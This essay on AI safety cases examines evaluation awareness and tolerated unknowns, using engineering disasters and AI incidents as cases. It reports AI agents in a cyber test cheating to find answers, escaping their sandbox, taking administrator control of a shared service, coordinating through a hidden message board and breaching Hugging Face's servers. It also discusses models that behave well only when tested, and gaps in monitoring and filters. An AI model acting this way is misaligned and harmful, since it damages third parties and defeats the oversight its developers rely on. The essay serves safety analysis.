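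Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for safety cases, helps locate the doubt by separating two steps in the use of evidence. The evidence first supports a claim about something measured, such as "the model committed no sabotage in 10,000 tests". That claim then supports a claim about something useful, such as "the model will not commit sabotage in real use". Evaluation awareness doesn't affect the first claim, but it casts doubt on the inference from the first claim to the second.

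While a defeater to a claim is unresolved, that claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported, even if nobody has investigated the defeater. A developer therefore can't treat evaluation awareness as harmless merely because nobody has shown that it matters.

The developer has three ways to deal with a defeater. It can refute it, for instance by showing that the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. It can change the system or the argument, perhaps by building tests from real work that are harder to recognize. For its coding simulation, OpenAI showed a model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The model wrongly picked Astra's simulated run 42.6 percent of the time, fairly close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Finally, the developer can accept the defeater as a *residual doubt*.

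Bloomfield and Rushby allow a residual doubt only if its risk is below a threshold for concern. The risk depends on how likely the developer is to be wrong in treating the doubt as harmless, and on the worst that could happen as a result. They sort these doubts into four levels. The table lists the levels and adds invented examples about evaluation awareness.

| Level | Example | May it remain? |
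|---|---|---|
| Negligible | The model may be more polite in tests than with users | Yes, even if there are many like it |
| Minor | A coding agent may admit its mistakes more readily in tests, but people review its code | Only if such doubts are manageable together |
| Manageable | A few gaps of that kind, all of which the same review would catch | Yes |
| Significant | The model may hide a tendency to sabotage safety research | No, the developer must eliminate or mitigate it |

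An unknown that is tolerable for one claim can therefore block another. In the worked example, a catastrophe counts as 1,000,000 units of harm. If the threshold for concern is 10 units of expected harm, a doubt that could lead to a catastrophe can be left unresolved only if the chance that it was wrongly dismissed is below one in 100,000. The current evidence on evaluation awareness is far too weak to support that much confidence.

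Some developers might hope to reach high confidence by combining several kinds of evidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a fragment of an argument that a model can't help with cyberattacks. All seven parts of the fragment had to hold, and they found that 95 percent confidence in the whole required 99.3 percent confidence in each part. They expected this to be very hard to achieve, especially for judgments about the future.

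Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the methods behind that figure for general use, because those methods largely ignore how the parts of an argument support one another. In one of their examples, three claims have confidence levels of 90, 85 and 80 percent. If all three must be true and they are independent, confidence in the conclusion is 61 percent. If each claim is enough by itself to support the conclusion and the doubts about them are independent, confidence is 99.7 percent.

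Evaluation awareness can take away most of the advantage of combining tests. Suppose three sets of behavioral tests each leave a 10 percent doubt about whether a model is safe. If the doubts are independent, only 0.1 percent remains after all three. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the model recognizes every test and behaves well only for that reason, at least a 5 percent doubt remains, however many more sets of the same kind the developer adds.

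For grave behaviors, the developer therefore needs protection that would work even if the behavioral tests were worthless. Monitoring in real use could provide some, but a model that is harder to monitor would weaken that too. Limits on what the model can reach, and human approval for irreversible steps, depend much less on what the model reveals about itself. If these safeguards keep the possible loss small, the developer can deploy the model without knowing how many of its tests it recognized as tests.

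## When has this sorting gone wrong?

Engineers, regulators and AI companies have all treated dangerous questions as harmless. Scientists have also stopped work over dangers that turned out to be small. In most of these cases we know what people believed and why, and we can name a fairly easy check that would have corrected the mistake.

### The lithium that was supposed to do nothing

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a new kind of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. About 40 percent of the lithium in its fuel was lithium-6, which the designers knew would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The rest was lithium-7, which they assumed would add almost nothing to the yield. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts it at roughly 5 to 6.

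The designers had expected lithium-7 to absorb neutrons without producing tritium. But the fastest neutrons in the explosion split the lithium-7, which released tritium and left neutrons free to cause further reactions.

Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The causes included both the yield and the commanders' decision to go ahead after a late forecast showed less favorable winds. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

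The designers knew that their forecast of 6 megatons was uncertain, but they were thinking of uncertainty about the reactions they had included. If they had allowed for a 30 percent error either way, their range would have been 4.2 to 7.8 megatons, and the actual yield would still have been about twice the upper end.

Measuring how lithium-7 reacts with very fast neutrons would have caught the mistake, and so would a crude worst-case calculation. If all the lithium had reacted as readily as the 40 percent the designers were counting on, and the yield had risen in proportion, the predicted 6 megatons would have become 15. The match with the actual yield is a coincidence, since yields don't scale so simply, but the calculation would have shown how much the safety plan depended on lithium-7 not reacting.

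### How foam became a maintenance matter

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing through the damage as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described how NASA had come to accept such strikes.

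NASA's original requirements didn't allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle, because the heat shield wasn't built to withstand it. But foam came off on the first flight, in 1981, and the board found foam loss on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions with usable images. Shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their heat-shield tiles. Technicians repaired the dents, and managers gradually came to see foam as a maintenance matter that might delay the next launch but didn't threaten the crew. They described the strikes as "in-family", which meant NASA had seen and understood the problem before.

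The evidence for this was mainly that every shuttle hit by foam had landed safely. The foam that hit Columbia came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the struts that held the shuttle's nose to the tank. This ramp had lost foam on at least six earlier missions without a disaster. But at 95 percent confidence, six safe outcomes are consistent with a chance of disaster as high as about 39 percent each time. Foam had destroyed none of the 112 earlier shuttle flights, but at the same confidence level, even that record is consistent with a chance as high as about 2.6 percent per flight.

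In October 2002, foam from the same place hit one of the shuttle's boosters. NASA had classed the earlier bipod foam losses it knew about as in-flight anomalies, which managers had to resolve before the next flight. This time managers asked for a study instead, and its deadline slipped until after Columbia's launch.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get images of the wing, but managers didn't pursue them. Analysts estimated the damage with a formula based on tests with debris about 1/400 the size of the piece that hit Columbia.

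After the accident, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel, and it made a hole about 16 inches across. NASA could have done this test at any time in the previous two decades. Images from orbit would have been useful too, because the board judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had learned of the damage early enough. The managers were wrong about the foam, and they also seem to have wrongly thought that nothing could be done about a damaged wing, so knowing about it would be worthless.

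### A hazard rating that assumed quick pilots

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain maneuvers so the plane would handle like earlier 737s. It was unclear what would happen if MCAS came on when it shouldn't. Boeing rated this failure in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

The rating determined how much protection the software needed. The rules allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic failure only about once in a billion, and no single fault may cause a catastrophic one. MCAS could therefore act on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

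Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and counteract it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the plane's tail surface as MCAS would, but had not reproduced a broken sensor, which would also set off several confusing alarms. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had already taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", according to a 2020 House of Representatives committee report.

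In 2016 Boeing then extended the MCAS software to lower speeds and let it move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times the original limit of 0.6. MCAS could also come on again after the pilots had corrected it. The safety analysis Boeing gave the regulator didn't fully reflect these changes.

In October 2018, a Lion Air flight from Jakarta crashed after a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS, killing 189 people. The same plane had the same fault the day before, but an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit helped the crew land safely. The US Federal Aviation Administration then estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It told pilots to follow an existing emergency procedure and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019, before the fix was ready, an Ethiopian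 Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people.

Boeing could have caught the error by testing ordinary crews in a simulator with a failed sensor and all the alarms it triggers. If it had redone the hazard assessment after the 2016 changes, it would have had an obvious occasion to run that test. The regulator made a different mistake after the first crash. It knew the question was serious but relied on the pilots as a safeguard, even though one crew had just failed to save their plane.

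### The test that nobody monitored closely

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran them with some safeguards off, inside sandboxes, which are isolated computers, with no direct internet access. OpenAI describes in its technical report how the models got out anyway. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers, and downloaded four private code repositories.

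The agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents working on hard tasks guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They had read about the test online and wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answer, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

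OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it didn't use them on these cyber tests. OpenAI explained in August that it had focused monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs. It thought these carried the highest risk because they could combine capable models with tools, sensitive systems and network access. The cyber tests also had capable models and tools, but the sandbox was supposed to limit losses. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining flaws nobody had known about.

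The question of what the agents might do was therefore a tolerated unknown, and staff kept it that way through several warnings:

- On May 12, during a training run, an agent used a shared software service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and turned the service into a message board.
- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.
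- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the cyber test and found the message board, but the on-call responders advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
- On July 5, after the service had failed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, and the cyber tests resumed on July 7.

The leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. By July 8, the agents had regained internet access and built a new board. OpenAI didn't connect its models to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

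OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that watching agents' logs closely is "101 of agent monitoring", as Forlini reported. Running the monitors wouldn't have spoiled the test, since a monitor can watch a model without limiting what it does.

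But OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight when it improved the monitors it used in its investigation, which made the incident easier to recognize. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the breach and led staff to the right test, but they let the test continue. A rule for stopping, like the 30-minute rule OpenAI adopted afterward, would probably have helped more than another alert.

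Some agents read the message board, recognized that the others were breaking into real systems, and declined to join. Anyone who sampled only those runs would have been reassured.

### Eleven months without a filter

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and judge their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), citing the company's August Risk Report, reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges.

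The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both blocking and logging. As a result, nobody had a record of flagged messages that might have led them to ask why the filters weren't stopping those messages. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about.

Anthropic had not assessed the size of this gap when it published its February 2026 Risk Report, which left the feedback platforms off its list of places where someone might misuse a model. The report rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low". In August, Anthropic corrected that rating to "low".

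Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed on the platforms during those months to look for harm. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from *red-teaming*, in which people test a model by trying to get harmful answers from it. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with both legitimate and potentially dangerous uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

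This is good evidence, but it doesn't rule out an attacker working as a red-teamer. Anthropic also acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. An attacker in that role could have asked for dangerous help without looking out of place. About 378 flagged transcripts came from red-teaming outside Anthropic's own teams. If staff drew their 30 from these and found nothing wrong, up to about 34 of the 378 could still be concerning, with 95 percent confidence. Reading the other 348 would have taken little extra work.

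A simple check would have found the gap in the first week. Anthropic could have picked a harmless request that the classifiers were sure to block, sent it through every route people use to reach its models, and checked whether the classifiers blocked it each time. Anthropic would have needed a complete list of those routes, and making the list might itself have exposed the omission.

Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were other similar problems. Mowshowitz thinks this is the right worry, and adds that people who claim to have beaten the classifiers may instead have found a way around them. Another failure on the same platforms supports this worry. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Claude Mythos Preview without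 its biological classifiers. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

### The danger that turned out to be small

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Nobody knew, so Berg postponed the experiment.

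In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The scientists had no evidence that either was harmful. They treated the question as blocking because the possible harm was severe, an organism that spreads can't be recalled, and a short wait seemed unlikely to set research back much.

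In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions. The more dangerous an experiment might be, the more secure the laboratory had to be. For many experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The participants still ruled out a few kinds of experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the scheme into detailed guidelines in 1976.

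At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* couldn't readily become an epidemic germ. Researchers at NIH put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria either failed to infect the mice or did so far less readily than the virus itself. NIH relaxed its rules in 1978 and again in 1980, and soon most experiments needed no special approval.

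Years of work without an accident also helped persuade people. That part of the argument resembles NASA's reasoning about foam. In the mouse experiment, however, the researchers set up conditions in which harm should have appeared if the danger was real. NASA did the equivalent test only after it had lost Columbia.

The 1974 pause lasted about seven months and covered a narrow set of experiments. The rules that followed probably set research back more, though there is no agreed estimate of how much. Researchers couldn't clone most tumor viruses for several years, which delayed cancer research. In 1978, the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert and his team had to take their human insulin experiment to a high-security laboratory in England, where it failed because of contamination. Genentech, which used synthetic DNA that the strict rules didn't cover, had already made human insulin. James Watson,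 who had signed the 1974 letter, later publicly regretted it.

Berg and the other signatories were right to pause, given what they knew, but the rules outlasted the doubt that justified them. The same can happen when a developer adds safeguards because it can't rule out a capability. If nobody is responsible for producing the evidence needed to lift them, a temporary precaution can easily become permanent.

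The conference organizers concentrated on accidents and also set aside biological weapons. The scientists overestimated the danger of accidents and gave almost no attention to weapons, which were the more serious danger. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was secretly expanding a weapons program that would use the new genetic methods.

### Warnings that did not reopen the question

Someone needs to re-examine a tolerated unknown when new evidence arrives. In three of these cases, people had such evidence and enough time to use it.

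| Case | Warning | Time before the next harm |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia | Foam hit a booster in October 2002 | About three months, until launch |
| 737 MAX | The Lion Air crash in October 2018 | More than four months |
| Hugging Face | Staff saw forbidden internet access in late May 2026 | About six weeks |
| Castle Bravo | None, as the fuel was new | None |
| Classifier gap | None on record, as logging was off | No clear harm found |

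In the first three cases, a rule set in advance could have forced a review. For example, NASA could have required one after any strike larger than those it had tested, and OpenAI after any unauthorized internet access. Setting the rule early matters because, by the time a warning arrives, a launch date or test schedule usually depends on the warning being judged harmless. NASA was under pressure to finish part of the space station by February 2004, and formally declaring an anomaly could have delayed the next flight.

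Such a rule would have been useless for Castle Bravo or the classifier gap, because nothing happened to trigger it. Even an excellent system for responding to incidents will miss an error that causes no incidents before it causes a disaster. Only a planned review could have helped, in which someone identifies the safety case's assumptions and tests the ones that would be worst to get wrong.

Surviving a warning can also make people less careful. The Lion Air plane landed safely the day before it crashed. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet in May without causing harm that the company noticed. Both safe outcomes depended partly on luck, or on a person who might not be there next time. A near miss should raise the estimated chance of a disaster, because it shows that a protection has already failed.

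### Has hindsight chosen the cases?

We know so much about Columbia because an accident board investigated its loss. Boards don't investigate the many problems managers dismissed that never hurt anyone, so dismissed warnings look like better predictors of disaster than they are.

Suppose an organization classes 1,000 open questions as harmless and is wrong about two. Suppose also that a warning sign appears beforehand in 90 percent of the dangerous cases and 30 percent of the harmless ones. Investigators would find a missed warning behind almost every disaster. But about 301 of the 1,000 questions would produce a warning, and only about two of those would be dangerous. If the organization stopped work at every warning, it would stop about 167 times for each disaster it prevented.

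Pausing a test run for a day costs little, so OpenAI should still accept 167 false alarms to prevent one attack on another company. Grounding an airline fleet 167 times would cost far more, though after a crash that killed 189 people, the odds that the warning was real were much higher than one in 167. An organization's response to a warning should depend on the cost of stopping and on how often such warnings are real, and studying only disasters can't show how often they are real.

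Correct decisions are also easy to overlook in hindsight. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They treated this as a question they had to answer before the test, calculated that it couldn't happen, and went ahead. Their calculation was right, so people rarely cite it as a success of risk assessment. A precaution that works can also look unnecessary. Delays that prevent nothing are hard to see too, because no board investigates a medicine that arrived two years late.

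Some errors are missing from the record because nobody has found them. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the company's earliest hacking incident, in April 2026, had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI's models had been caught later, Anthropic might well have found its incidents later too.

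The classifier gap is therefore an unusually useful case. Anthropic reported it even though it had no known victims, so its place in the record doesn't depend on a bad outcome. A company could estimate its error rate by rechecking a random sample of the questions it once classed as harmless, including those that never caused trouble. If 5 of 100 old classifications turned out to be wrong, managers would know roughly how far to trust the next one.
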